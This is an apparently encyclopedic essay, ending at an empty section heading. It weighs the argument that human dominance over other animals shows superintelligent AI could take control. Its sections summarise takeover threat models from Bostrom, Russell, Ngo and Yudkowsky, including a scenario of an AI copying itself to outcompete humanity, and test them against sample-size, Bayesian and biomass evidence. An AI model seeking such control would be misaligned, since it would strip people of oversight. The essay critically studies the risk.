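# Human Dominance over Other Species as Evidence for Superintelligence

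## The argument from human dominance

The argument from human dominance is one of the most common reasons people give for thinking that superintelligent machines are possible and would be dangerous. Humans control other animals' land, numbers and often survival. Many of those animals are stronger than humans, so people usually attribute human control to intelligence. A machine that surpassed human intelligence might then come to control humans in much the same way. Several of the best-known books on AI risk contain some form of this comparison. Critics reply that it generalises from the history of one species.

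*Dominance* here means one species' control over the land, numbers and survival of others. A species can be abundant or survive for a very long time without any such control. A *superintelligence* is a system that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks.

### The main versions

The worry that machines will take control is older than the comparison with other species. Alan Turing, who founded computer science, said in a 1951 lecture in Manchester that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He concluded, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) quotes the lecture in *If We Succeed* and explains what he takes to be the reasoning behind it. Intelligence gives humans power over other species, and humans will build systems more intelligent than themselves, so they will have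 to find a way to keep power forever over systems much more powerful than they are. Russell added the comparison with other species, which does not appear in the words he quotes from the lecture.

Most of the modern form of the argument was already present in *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's (2009) answer to the Edge website's question "What will change everything?" He wrote that humanity owes its position to the ingenuity of its brains, which are also responsible for complex social organisation and accumulated technical and scientific advances. He thought human brain power was arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. This implicitly treats culture as a product of individual intelligence, whereas later writers leave open whether it is a rival explanation of human power.

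The gorilla comparison appeared five years later in a book with the same title, *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014). "Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but we have cleverer brains," Bostrom wrote. He argued that just as the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, the fate of humans would come to depend on what a machine superintelligence did. He said only that such a machine "could" become very powerful, and he noted that humans, unlike the gorillas, get to make the first move.

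In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell starts from the claim that everything civilisation has to offer is the product of human intelligence. In the key passage, reprinted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he describes how the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally created the lineage that led to humans around ten million years ago. Gorillas now have no future beyond what humans "deign to allow". Russell's *gorilla problem* is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. Much of the passage's force comes from casting the gorillas' ancestors as creators, which makes them resemble AI developers.

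The name "second species argument" comes from *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.) The Economist's review of Bostrom's book had earlier used a similar phrase, "introducing a second intelligent species onto Earth". In Ngo's version, people control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology. AIs will eventually do better at the tasks by which people maintain this control, and if they do not want to obey, humanity might become "only Earth's second most powerful 'species'".

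Ngo conceded that this short statement relied on vague concepts and intuitions, and he replaced it with four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, their goals will conflict with human ones, and they will end up in control of humanity's future. He was most confident in the first claim, and next most confident that AIs of this kind would gain control if their goals conflicted with human ones. He was least confident that they would be agents with large-scale goals. He allowed that his arguments about machine goals might have relied too much on anthropomorphism. He still thought that nobody could predict the effects of AGIs without considering their motivations, because people owed their success to a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as to intelligence.

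The most recent book-length statement, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), puts the argument in its first chapter, "Humanity's Special Power" (title given in the online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 1*). Another page of the supplement, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, offers the mock statistic that humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees none. Yudkowsky and Soares say that something about human brains put the fate of the planet in human hands, whatever science eventually decides that something is. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports their inference that, because intelligence made humans the dominant species, a greater intelligence would displace them. They give the example of orangutans, whose forests people destroy for the land even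 though most people wish them well.

These versions differ in strength. Russell poses a problem and spends much of his book proposing a solution. Bostrom says that humanity's fate would depend on the machines, which could turn out well or badly. Ngo's conclusion holds only if the machines have certain goals. Yudkowsky and Soares make a very confident prediction. All of them attribute human dominance to a difference in intelligence and expect a further difference to have a similar effect.

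The comparison also serves to rebut Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who has argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, answers that chimpanzees probably beat humans at short-term memory. By Kelly's reasoning, humans would then not be smarter than chimpanzees, even though humans dominate them. The reply counters the claim that no comparison is possible, but it does not show that intelligence forms a single scale with levels above the human one.

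### What these authors mean by intelligence

Proponents of this argument use "intelligence" to mean more than IQ or book learning. Bostrom included creativity, social intuition and wisdom. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) uses the word for a loose cluster of abilities, such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing, remembering, imagining and cooperating. A more intelligent being is better at these. He grants that the cluster has many dimensions but thinks beings can still be compared, just as a mansion can be a better house than a shack even though houses differ in many respects.

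Two other definitions are based on results. In the tradition that Russell describes, a machine is intelligent to the extent that one can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into *prediction*, which is anticipating what one will observe, and *steering*, which is acting to bring about a particular outcome. Anything that does this work counts as intelligent, regardless of how it works internally. Their examples, in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, are the stock market, which predicts short-term share prices, and the chess program Stockfish, which steers games towards checkmate. Each is intelligent within a narrow domain, though they have almost nothing in common internally.

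How intelligence is defined affects how much the argument can prove. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. If intelligence is also defined as the ability to achieve objectives, the claim that humans are powerful because they are intelligent is true but nearly circular, and it explains nothing. Carlsmith avoids this problem by stating that he does not mean "optimization power" or the achieving of objectives. On his definition, one can ask whether better planning, learning and remembering produced human power, and the answer could be no. Yudkowsky and Soares take an intermediate position. They recommend using "intelligence" as a label for a phenomenon that nobody yet understands well, but they place the phenomenon in the brain, which gives critics a claim to dispute. Carlsmith's cluster of abilities is the most useful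 of these definitions for testing the argument against evidence.

Definitions of superintelligence vary less. Bostrom defines it as a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". Yudkowsky and Soares, quoted in the LessWrong review *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider*, define it as a mind that far outdoes people at "almost every sort of steering and prediction problem". The "almost" is sensible, because a machine that surpassed people at everything except, say, judging perfume would still be a superintelligence in any sense that matters.

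### Three forms of superintelligence

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence that the book distinguishes. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only faster, so the outside world seems very slow to it. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on tasks that divide into parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, but it need not be faster or better at the tasks humans can do.

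People can picture the speed and collective forms of superintelligence without thinking of animals. They can imagine a competent engineer doing a week's work in a minute, or ten thousand engineers working together. Quality superintelligence is harder to picture because, by definition, it involves feats that no human has performed. Bostrom explains it by analogy with the difference between other animals and humans, or between humans who have a certain cognitive capacity and humans who lack it. Most people suppose that a chimpanzee with a thousand years to think would still not design a bridge. A quality superintelligence would have some advantage of that kind over people.

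The comparison with animals is therefore part of the definition of quality superintelligence. To say that quality superintelligence is possible is to say that something like the gap between animals and humans could occur again, with humans at the lower end. The analogy makes the idea intelligible, but it doesn't establish whether anything real fits the description, and citing the chimpanzee again as evidence adds no independent support.

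Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach weakens the point somewhat. The three forms of superintelligence differ in their *direct reach*, meaning the tasks they are good at to begin with. But they have the same *indirect reach*, because each could eventually build the others. If that is right, a fast enough mind of human quality could design a mind of higher quality, provided that such minds can exist.

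### The argument in four premises

Taken together, the versions come to this:

1. Humans dominate other species.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent.
3. Intelligence continues upward past the human level.
4. A being further up would stand to humans as humans stand to other animals.

The first premise is an observation, though one can argue about how far human control extends and when it began. The second is a causal claim about the past. The third, which concerns minds nobody has yet observed, is that there is *headroom*, a distance between human ability and the highest ability that is physically achievable. Russell puts the burden of proof on those who deny this, by asking what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. That is a fair challenge to anyone who says there is no headroom at all, but it doesn't establish how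 much there is, and the fourth premise depends on the amount. A being slightly cleverer than the cleverest person would not obviously control humanity's fate. The usual measure of a sufficient difference is the *chimpanzee–human gap*, the difference in ability and power between those two species.

*Second species argument for AI x-risk*, an AI Impacts wiki page by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart (2024), breaks the reasoning up differently ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential). The first step is that when humans and other animals want the same land, humans tend to get their way because they are more cognitively capable. The second step infers from this that the arrival of another "species" with superior cognitive abilities would take the future out of human hands and strip it of most of its value. The third is that AI will be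 that species. Nearly everything disputable in the argument is in the second step, which generalizes from one past case to all superior minds. That step also makes a further claim about value, but how good a machine-run future would be depends on what the machines aim at, and the history of humans and gorillas gives no evidence about that.

AI Impacts lists three counterarguments to the second premise. First, elephants are much more intelligent than moths, yet it is not clear that elephants have dominated moths in any sense. Second, "cognitive abilities" is a very broad term. A calculator surpasses every human at arithmetic without dominating anyone, so one would have to say which abilities matter. Third, human dominance may come from the ability to communicate and to store information in culture and artefacts, rather than from individual cleverness. Russell lists a calculator argument among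 the objections that hardly merit refutation, but he is rejecting the crude inference that superhuman AI must be harmless because calculators were. The AI Impacts point is better because the word "intelligence" does not specify which abilities led to control.

Carlsmith assesses the argument more carefully than most of its supporters do, and calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Human control over other species still has limits. It is also debatable whether intelligence best explains the control humans do have, since a single human without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Carlsmith gives most weight to the objection that chimpanzees did nothing intentional to steer human evolution, while humans will control many aspects of the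 process that produces intelligent machines.

The example of the mice seriously weakens the fourth premise. If greater intelligence generally brought dominance, chimpanzees would have some, but they have almost none. A defender can answer that intelligence brings power only beyond a certain threshold, which humans have crossed and chimpanzees have not. This would explain the human case, but humans are already past that threshold, and the answer gives no reason to expect a second one. The objection about steering is weaker, because it bears only on whether superior minds would take over, not on whether they are possible. Carlsmith himself adds that control over the process may prove inadequate.

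In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent. But he based those estimates on a separate argument with six premises about incentives, goals and deployment, in which human dominance is only background. In 2024, in a passage that AI Impacts reproduces, he called the second species argument the most succinct one for AI risk and said he liked it as an "intuition pump", but repeated that its logic was very far from airtight. It seems suited to that use in a brief conversation, but anyone making a longer case has to explain what the intuition rests on.

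### Three conclusions that people run together

Readers of the gorilla passage tend to come away believing three things at once:

- Superintelligence is possible.
- There is another step in intelligence as large as the chimpanzee–human gap.
- Whoever takes that step gains control.

Superintelligence could be possible without another step as large as the one from chimpanzees to humans. A machine that did everything a first-rate scientist, lawyer or general does, only thousands of times faster and with fewer mistakes, would far exceed the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Unlike a chimpanzee faced with a chemistry paper, people could still follow any piece of the machine's work if they had the time.

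A step of that size could also exist without bringing control. Russell's own programme depends on this possibility. It aims to build machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. Ngo's doubts about whether AIs would have large-scale goals also support the possibility, since a superior mind with no drive to rule might not take control.

Machines might even gain control without any such step. AI Frontiers reports that Yudkowsky and Soares, in a fictional scenario in their book, suggest that an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would outcompete humanity. It could think faster than a human, work around the clock and copy itself almost at once, whereas a human takes about twenty years to reach adulthood. Such a takeover would require numbers, speed and coordination, but not a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a gorilla's. Yudkowsky and Soares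 press the comparison with animals hardest, yet their case for alarm could hold without it.

The human record supports these conclusions to different degrees. Humans are an *existence proof* of human-level intelligence in a physical system, meaning that their existence shows it is possible. They don't show that any higher level is possible. The gap between humans and other species could serve as a model for a second step, but it gives no reason to expect one. The record bears most directly on control, since it includes at least one case in which a cognitively superior species came to control the fate of others.

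The best-known objection is that the record holds only one case of high intelligence followed by great power, that of humans. One case cannot establish a *trend*, a relation supported by enough independent cases to predict new ones. It is even less able to establish that a ladder of *intelligence levels*, each beyond the grasp of the minds below, continues above our own. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* finds the analogy "pretty compelling" before questioning it, which is a common response to the argument.

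*What a single case can establish* examines the objection, which bears on the step from the first two premises to the last two. *Human dominance: its extent and its date* tests premise 1. Two sections cover premise 2, which makes both a general claim and a particular one. *Intelligence and success among other animals* examines whether brains and power are related across species, and *Individual intelligence and culture as causes of human power* examines what produced human power. *Intelligence as a single scale with levels* tests premise 3's assumption that there is an "upward" direction in which intelligence could continue. *Whether the step from chimpanzee to human can be repeated* tests premise 4. *Other grounds for expecting machines to exceed human intelligence* then returns to premise 3 with evidence that does not depend on human dominance.

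## What a single case can establish

A single case can prove that something is possible. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's comparison with flight: birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it. One sparrow would have been enough to show this. But an engineer in 1890 could not have learned from any number of sparrows whether anything could fly faster than sound. To find out how performance changes with design, the engineer would have needed either very different flying things or a theory of aerodynamics.

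The existence of humans proves that matter can produce human-level intelligence. Someone who thinks that the mind is not physical will reject this step. The philosopher David Chalmers guards against this objection in his version of the argument by specifying that evolution worked "mechanically and non-miraculously". Humans and chimpanzees also prove that a gap as wide as the one between them can develop in about six million years. Neither proof covers intelligence above the human level.

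Establishing a trend between intelligence and power takes examples at several levels of each. Some invented numbers show how little the human case settles. Give chimpanzees an ability of 1 and a power of 0, give humans an ability of 3 and a power of 100, and suppose that a machine reaches an ability of 6. Each of these rules fits both species exactly:

| Rule for power at ability *c* | Chimpanzees (*c* = 1) | Humans (*c* = 3) | Machine (*c* = 6) |
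|---|---|---|---|
| Step: 0 up to some point between 1 and 3, then 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Line: 50(*c* − 1) | 0 | 100 | 250 |
| Curve: 25(*c* − 1)² | 0 | 100 | 625 |

On the step, the machine has exactly as much power as people. It could still do harm, but people would not be in the gorillas' position. On the curve, it has more than six times as much power as people. All these rules pass through both points, so the history of humans and chimpanzees cannot favour one over the others. People who find the gorilla comparison frightening usually assume something like the line or the curve, which that history does not establish. The machine's ability score is also arbitrary. If it were 4, the line would give 150 and the curve 225.

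### The sample-size objection

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, makes the point without mathematics. Its author, who describes the post as "underinformed musings", wants something better than "a sample size of 1", so looks for other animals that live side by side and differ in intelligence. Chimpanzees share their range with lions and leopards, and ought to dominate them if the smarter animal generally won. But chimpanzees don't appear to reshape their surroundings for their own purposes, and the cats kill them fairly often. The author also knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the local ecosystem.

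The author concludes that humans probably won because some qualitative difference separates them from other animals and whoever is on the smarter side of it wins, rather than because of a general rule that the "smarter animal wins". A similar divide might separate future machines from humans, but the author calls this "a genuinely open question" and has seen no reason to be, say, 90 per cent confident that there will be one.

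The leopards are also a single case. That case is enough to refute the claim that smarter animals always dominate less intelligent ones, but testing the weaker claim that smarter animals tend to do so would require a survey of many species.

Most of the replies under the post try to explain the divide, and they disagree about whether it could recur. One commenter attributes it to humans accumulating knowledge over generations, and argues that machines will surpass people at this because language models already take in far more text than anyone could read. Another reply grants that machines will very likely be better at it, but doubts that doing it better matters as much as doing it at all. A further commenter thinks that a creature either accumulates culture or doesn't, in which case machines could never be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees, and would differ only in speed. Others look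 for a new divide, such as machines' ability to copy themselves in minutes, when a human expert takes twenty or thirty years to train.

Two of the replies give reasons to doubt any general law. One attributes the human advantage to making better weapons than other animals have. If animals had natural weapons too good to beat, the benefits of human-level intelligence would not outweigh the drawbacks of a large brain, so on this view the power that intelligence brings depends on the environment. The other reply uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly commits to going straight beats a rational opponent, whose best response is to swerve, so the less thoughtful player can win. Another commenter asks whether luck, climate or geography might have helped one group of humans advance, which a single case cannot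 rule out.

The most useful reply extends the objection. If intelligence gives a species power over its environment only when it can organise in groups larger than its members could know personally, the commenter says, that is "still n=1". All other differences in intelligence between animals lie at low absolute levels, where other traits matter more, and "we just don't know where the next 'threshold' is." Neither side can settle this with the cases available, because the leopard example doesn't test a rule that applies only at high levels of intelligence, and humans are only one case.

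### Why millions of species make one case

Humans control the fate of gorillas, wolves, bison, tuna and a great many other animals. These examples count as one case rather than millions of separate confirmations, because the dominant species is the same every time. Humans have unusual intelligence, but they also have language, skilled hands, cooked food and cooperation among strangers. Each comparison with another animal involves all of these traits together.

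Suppose a left-handed chess champion has beaten a thousand right-handed opponents. The thousand wins are excellent evidence that the champion is strong, but they are hardly better evidence than the first win that left-handedness helps at chess, because the same player won every game. Finding out whether left-handedness helps would require watching other left-handers play.

Humans control many kinds of animals, including some that are faster, larger or more venomous than people, so human control does not depend on some weakness peculiar to gorillas. To learn what makes a species dominant, however, we would need to compare several dominant species.

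Biologists have the same trouble with life. Everything alive on Earth descends from one common ancestor, so it amounts to a single example, as Cleland (2019) explains in *Challenges for a Universal Theory of Life*. Philosophers call this the "N = 1 problem". A feature that all organisms share might be necessary for life anywhere, or the common ancestor might have happened to have it and passed it on. Examining more descendants would not settle which. *Is a General Theory of Life Possible?* (2013) adds that there is positive evidence that life on Earth may be unrepresentative of life in general. Human dominance could be unrepresentative too. If it grew out of an odd combination of traits, a mind that shared only our intelligence might do much worse or much better.

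### The same point in probabilities

Bayes' theorem makes it possible to state exactly how much the human case contributes. One starts with a probability for each hypothesis, the *prior*, and multiplies it by the *likelihood*, which is how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. Rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives the new probabilities. The hypotheses here are these:

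- *Smooth scaling*: power rises steadily with intelligence at every level.
- *One threshold*: power jumps somewhere between chimpanzees and humans, and intelligence beyond that adds little.
- *Repeated thresholds*: power jumps between chimpanzees and humans, and jumps again somewhere above humans.

The numbers in this example are invented. Let the priors be 0.4 for smooth scaling and 0.3 for each of the other two hypotheses. The first piece of evidence is that humans dominate other species. Each hypothesis implies this, so its likelihood is 1 under all three and the probabilities stay the same. Suppose the second piece of evidence is that ability does not track control among other animals, though whether it does is a question for the evidence on animals. This would be surprising under smooth scaling but not under the other two hypotheses, so let its likelihood be 0.2 under smooth scaling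 and 0.8 under each of the others.

| Hypothesis | Prior | After "humans dominate" | Likelihood of the animal evidence | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth scaling | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | about 0.14 |
| One threshold | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | about 0.43 |
| Repeated thresholds | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | about 0.43 |

Smooth scaling loses most of its support. The evidence supports one threshold and repeated thresholds equally, as would any discovery about which animals control which, because the two differ only above the human level. The ratio of their probabilities therefore stays the same. A sceptic who began with 0.5 for one threshold and 0.1 for repeated thresholds would finish with about 0.71 and 0.14, still five to one.

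The probability that a mind well above ours would have much more power is the sum of the probabilities of smooth scaling and repeated thresholds. With the priors in the table, the animal evidence lowers it from 0.7 to about 0.57. This weakens the argument from human dominance in this example, but not by much, and a reader who started out worried would still have reason to worry.

Human dominance is still strong evidence against the hypothesis that intelligence has nothing to do with power. If that hypothesis were true, it would be a remarkable coincidence that the most powerful species is also the most intelligent. The three hypotheses in the table avoid this problem only because anyone who frames them already knows about humans and makes them fit.

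### What could break the tie

Observing a mind above the human level would help show whether there is one threshold or a series of them, and AI systems may eventually provide such cases. The other way to tell is to find out why human power jumped when it did.

With a good theory, a few cases can support a conclusion that would otherwise require many. The philosopher of science John Norton gives the example of chemists who measure the melting point of a few samples of bismuth and report it as the melting point of bismuth everywhere. The same inference from a few samples of wax would be fragile, although its logical form is identical, because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. On Norton's view, an inductive inference is justified by some fact about its subject. In *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, the relevant fact is that bismuth is a chemical element, which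 gives chemists reason to think that their samples are representative.

Intelligence, as writers on AI risk use the word, looks more like wax, because the abilities in Carlsmith's cluster could come in many proportions. Power might depend mainly on one of those abilities. A machine could then be far more intelligent than people overall, with either no more of that ability or a great deal more.

In *Universal Biology*, Mariscal (2014) treats the lack of a second example of life as a reason for caution, but thinks that a strict enough analysis of causes can still reveal something about life everywhere. Elsewhere, he gives the example of the ratio of surface to volume, which limits the size of unassisted cells in a given medium. Biologists can expect the same limit on other planets because it follows from geometry.

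An equally secure account of the human case would explain what changed between chimpanzees and humans and whether it could change again. Candidates include language, social learning and cooperation, which Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, identifies as the main mental differences between the species. But a list of differences falls far short of a theory of what each contributed, and none of the candidates is nearly as well established as geometry.

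### How selection affects the evidence

People choose humans as an example of intelligence leading to power because humans are the most powerful species on the planet. The case was therefore not chosen at random from the animal kingdom, although it was treated that way in the examples so far. A researcher who studied wealth by interviewing only the richest person in the country would have the same problem, and would learn a lot about that person but not much about what makes people rich.

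People also could hardly have picked a different case to study, because only a species with language can ask why it dominates the others. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises when only certain outcomes leave someone able to observe them. Shulman and Bostrom examine it in a related argument, that engineers should be able to produce human intelligence before long because blind evolution did. They contrast two possibilities. Under *Non-hard Intelligence*, small improvements lead smoothly from primitive nervous systems to human-level brains, and such brains evolve on most planets with life. Under *Hard Intelligence*, they evolve on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, every civilisation that looks at its past will find that intelligence evolved on its planet.

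Whether one's own existence can count as evidence here depends on an unsettled dispute, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. A woman who knows this learns that her room is one of the first ten, and must judge how the coin landed.

Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), people should reason as if they were a random member of the set of all observers of some suitable kind. On heads everybody is in the first ten rooms, and on tails only one person in a hundred is, so she should give heads a probability of 100/101. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), her existence also favours hypotheses with more observers, which makes tails a hundred times likelier than heads before she sees her room number. The number then favours heads by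 the same factor, so she ends at even odds.

If the relevant observers are evolved intelligent beings, then under SSA the fact that humans evolved is no evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. SIA instead multiplies the odds on Non-hard Intelligence by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh almost any evidence against it. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that it may seem objectionable to draw such a strong conclusion about the world from almost no observation of it.

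Those who prefer SSA have to rely on facts that observers would not necessarily have found. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses developed memory and tool use independently. Crows and elephants are also impressively intelligent. Humans could have existed without any of this, so it is evidence that evolution can reach that level of intelligence without extraordinary luck, at least once nervous systems exist. It is only weak evidence about how hard it is to get from there to human intelligence. In slides on the subject, Shulman leaves open the possibility that the hard step lies between the intelligence of chimpanzees, crows or octopuses and that of humans.

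No other living species has taken that step, but this may be a result of human dominance rather than a sign that the step is very hard. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans have caused mass extinctions, including those of all other hominids, and have occupied the niche of dominant tool-user. If the first species to arrive usually shuts out the rest, most civilisations will find no comparable minds on their planet even where the step is easy.

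The astrophysicist Brandon Carter drew a gloomier conclusion from the same history. Intelligence took about 4 billion years to evolve on Earth, which can support life for perhaps 5.5 billion. Carter saw no reason in advance why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a planet, so he spread his prior over a huge range of times, most of them far shorter or far longer. If the typical time were far shorter, civilisations would usually appear early, but ours appeared late. Most of the remaining probability is on far longer times, which would mean that Earth was very lucky. Because Carter had only one case, this conclusion depends almost entirely on the shape of his prior.

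The timing of human evolution limits how many improbable steps it is likely to have involved. Suppose evolution had to complete *n* steps in order, each of which would normally take longer than the planet's habitable lifetime. Among planets that complete them all in time, the share that finish within the first fraction *f* of that lifetime is about *f* to the power *n*. Earth has about 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years left, so *f* is 0.8. Seven steps give 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, which matches the figure that Shulman and Bostrom take from the economist Robin Hanson. A hundred steps would make Earth's early finish extremely improbable. The model also implies that at most one such step is likely to have occurred since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. We can draw these conclusions from a single history only because the model relates it to the histories of planets that nobody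 has seen.

All of this concerns how often intelligence evolves, but the argument from human dominance depends on what intelligence confers once it exists. Human-level intelligence could be common in the universe and seldom bring control over other species, or it could be very rare but bring control every time it evolves.

Selection can distort the evidence about this as well. If a hundred planets each had one species as clever as humans, that species might come to dominate all the others on only ten of them, because on the other ninety it lacked hands, metals or luck. Shulman and Bostrom allow that some evolved intelligences, possibly including whales and dolphins, might be unable to manipulate the world well enough to produce technology. If only dominant species ever debate superintelligence, everyone in the debate will belong to a species whose intelligence brought it control, and none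 of them could tell from their own case that the true rate was one in ten. But language alone might be enough to start such a debate, so the strength of the distortion depends on how closely language is connected to power.

### Forecasting from one case

Defenders of the argument can accept nearly all of this and reply that someone who has to make decisions about AI must still assign some probability to a machine takeover, and cannot wait for a second example of a dominant species.

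Laplace's rule of succession says that after *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If humans are one success in one trial, the chance that the next great rise in intelligence also brings dominance is 2/3. But the result depends on what counts as a trial. Suppose we count every marked rise in intelligence in the history of animals, and that only the human one, out of ten, led to dominance. The chance is then 2/12, or about 17 per cent. The ten is invented, and neither way of counting is obviously correct. Still, 17 per cent is a high chance of losing control of the planet, and a critic who wants a much lower figure needs some further reason for it.

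The lack of a trend is not evidence of a ceiling on intelligence, so the sample-size objection gives no reason to expect one. The absence of minds above the human level would be evidence against their being possible only if they should have appeared by now. Shulman and Bostrom's account of evolution suggests otherwise. Greater intelligence often requires more energy and slows maturation, natural selection does not favor intelligence for its own sake, and the first species to develop technology may prevent others from doing so. Under those conditions, we would expect nothing on Earth to be smarter than humans, whether the physical limit were just above the human level or far beyond it.

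A critic who claims that power levels off at the human level is also making a forecast, based on the same two data points everyone else has. To defend that forecast, the critic needs evidence that whatever gave humans their power could work only once.

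## Human dominance: its extent and its date

People who dispute what one case can support take for granted that humans dominate other species. But humans do badly by two common measures of biological success, total weight and length of survival, and some critics have used those measures to challenge the whole argument. It is also uncertain when humans became dominant, and the date affects what could have caused their dominance.

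### Biomass

*Biomass* is the combined weight of all the living members of a group, which allows a comparison between creatures as different as whales and mites. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, drew on hundreds of studies to estimate it for every kingdom of life. They counted only carbon, because organisms differ in how much water they hold. These are some of their estimates, in gigatonnes (billions of tonnes) of carbon:

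| Group | Biomass (Gt C) |
|---|---|
| All life | 550 |
| Plants | 450 |
| Bacteria | 70 |
| Marine arthropods (mostly crustaceans) | 1 |
| Fish | 0.7 |
| Land arthropods (insects, spiders, mites) | 0.2 |
| Livestock | 0.1 |
| Humans | 0.06 |
| Antarctic krill, a single species | 0.05 |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 |

Humans make up about one nine-thousandth of the total mass of living things. Bacteria outweigh them more than a thousand times, although the bacterial estimate could be ten times too high or too low. One species of krill and the world's termites each weigh nearly as much as humanity.

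Later work has changed some of the numbers but not the ranking. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (2023), by Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, puts the dry weight of all land arthropods at about 300 million tonnes (range 100 to 500 million), similar to that of humanity and its livestock. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), by Lior Greenspoon and colleagues, gives a live weight of about 1,100 million tonnes for people and domesticated mammals together. Wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s and now weigh less than half that. The Weizmann Institute of Science, where Greenspoon works, puts the present figure at 60 million tonnes.

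Estimates of wild mammal biomass are disputed. Critics of an earlier estimate by the same group used local population densities to calculate a total of 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, called the population sizes used unreasonably high and pointed out that ten species made up about 85 per cent of the total. Even if the critics were right, people and their animals would still far outweigh wild mammals.

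Biomass measures how abundant a species is, not how much control it has over other species. Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals* reports 420 million tonnes of cattle and 390 million tonnes of people, yet people decide where nearly all cattle live and when most of them die.

### Control over land, numbers and survival

The gorilla comparison depends on people having a large effect on what happens to gorillas, while gorillas have almost no effect on what happens to people. Ranking species by weight doesn't show this asymmetry, but the changes one species has made to the land, numbers and survival of others may.

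*Land.* People have altered 70 per cent of the land on which plants could grow, according to *Circling the drain*, a review of the extinction crisis, and the weight of vegetation on land has fallen by about half since farming began. "Altered" is a loose word, because people do not necessarily decide what lives on land they have altered. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* gives a firmer figure, reporting that livestock production takes up more than a quarter of the world's land surface. Farmers and herders strongly influence which big animals live on that land.

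Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the biomass of wild mammals has fallen about sixfold since before humans began to affect it. Over the same period, the total biomass of all mammals rose about fourfold, from 0.04 to 0.17 gigatonnes of carbon, because of people and livestock. The starting figure is uncertain. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* suggests that it is too low and criticizes the media and campaigners for largely ignoring the uncertainty. If it is too low, the total has risen less than fourfold and wild mammals have declined more than sixfold.

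According to *Circling the drain*, just under 700 species of vertebrates are known to have disappeared from the wild since about 1500, most of them completely and a few surviving only in human care. Extinction counts leave out much of what people have done to other species. Since the 1850s, the total biomass of wild marine mammals has fallen by about 70 per cent, while only about 2 per cent of their species have gone extinct.

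Organisms can have large effects on other species without controlling them. Cyanobacteria, microbes that live by photosynthesis, filled the atmosphere with oxygen billions of years ago and changed the conditions of life for nearly everything that came after them. That effect was larger than any humans have had, and it didn't require a brain. But cyanobacteria could not have done otherwise, so no other species' fate depended on their choices.

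The best evidence for control comes from animals that are recovering. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) report in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* that since the early 1960s beaver numbers in Europe have grown by more than 16,000 per cent and wolf numbers by more than 1,800 per cent. They attribute the recovery to greater tolerance among people. If wolves can return because voters and farmers have changed their minds about them, their fate depends on people in the way Bostrom and Russell describe.

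### Whether persistence answers the argument

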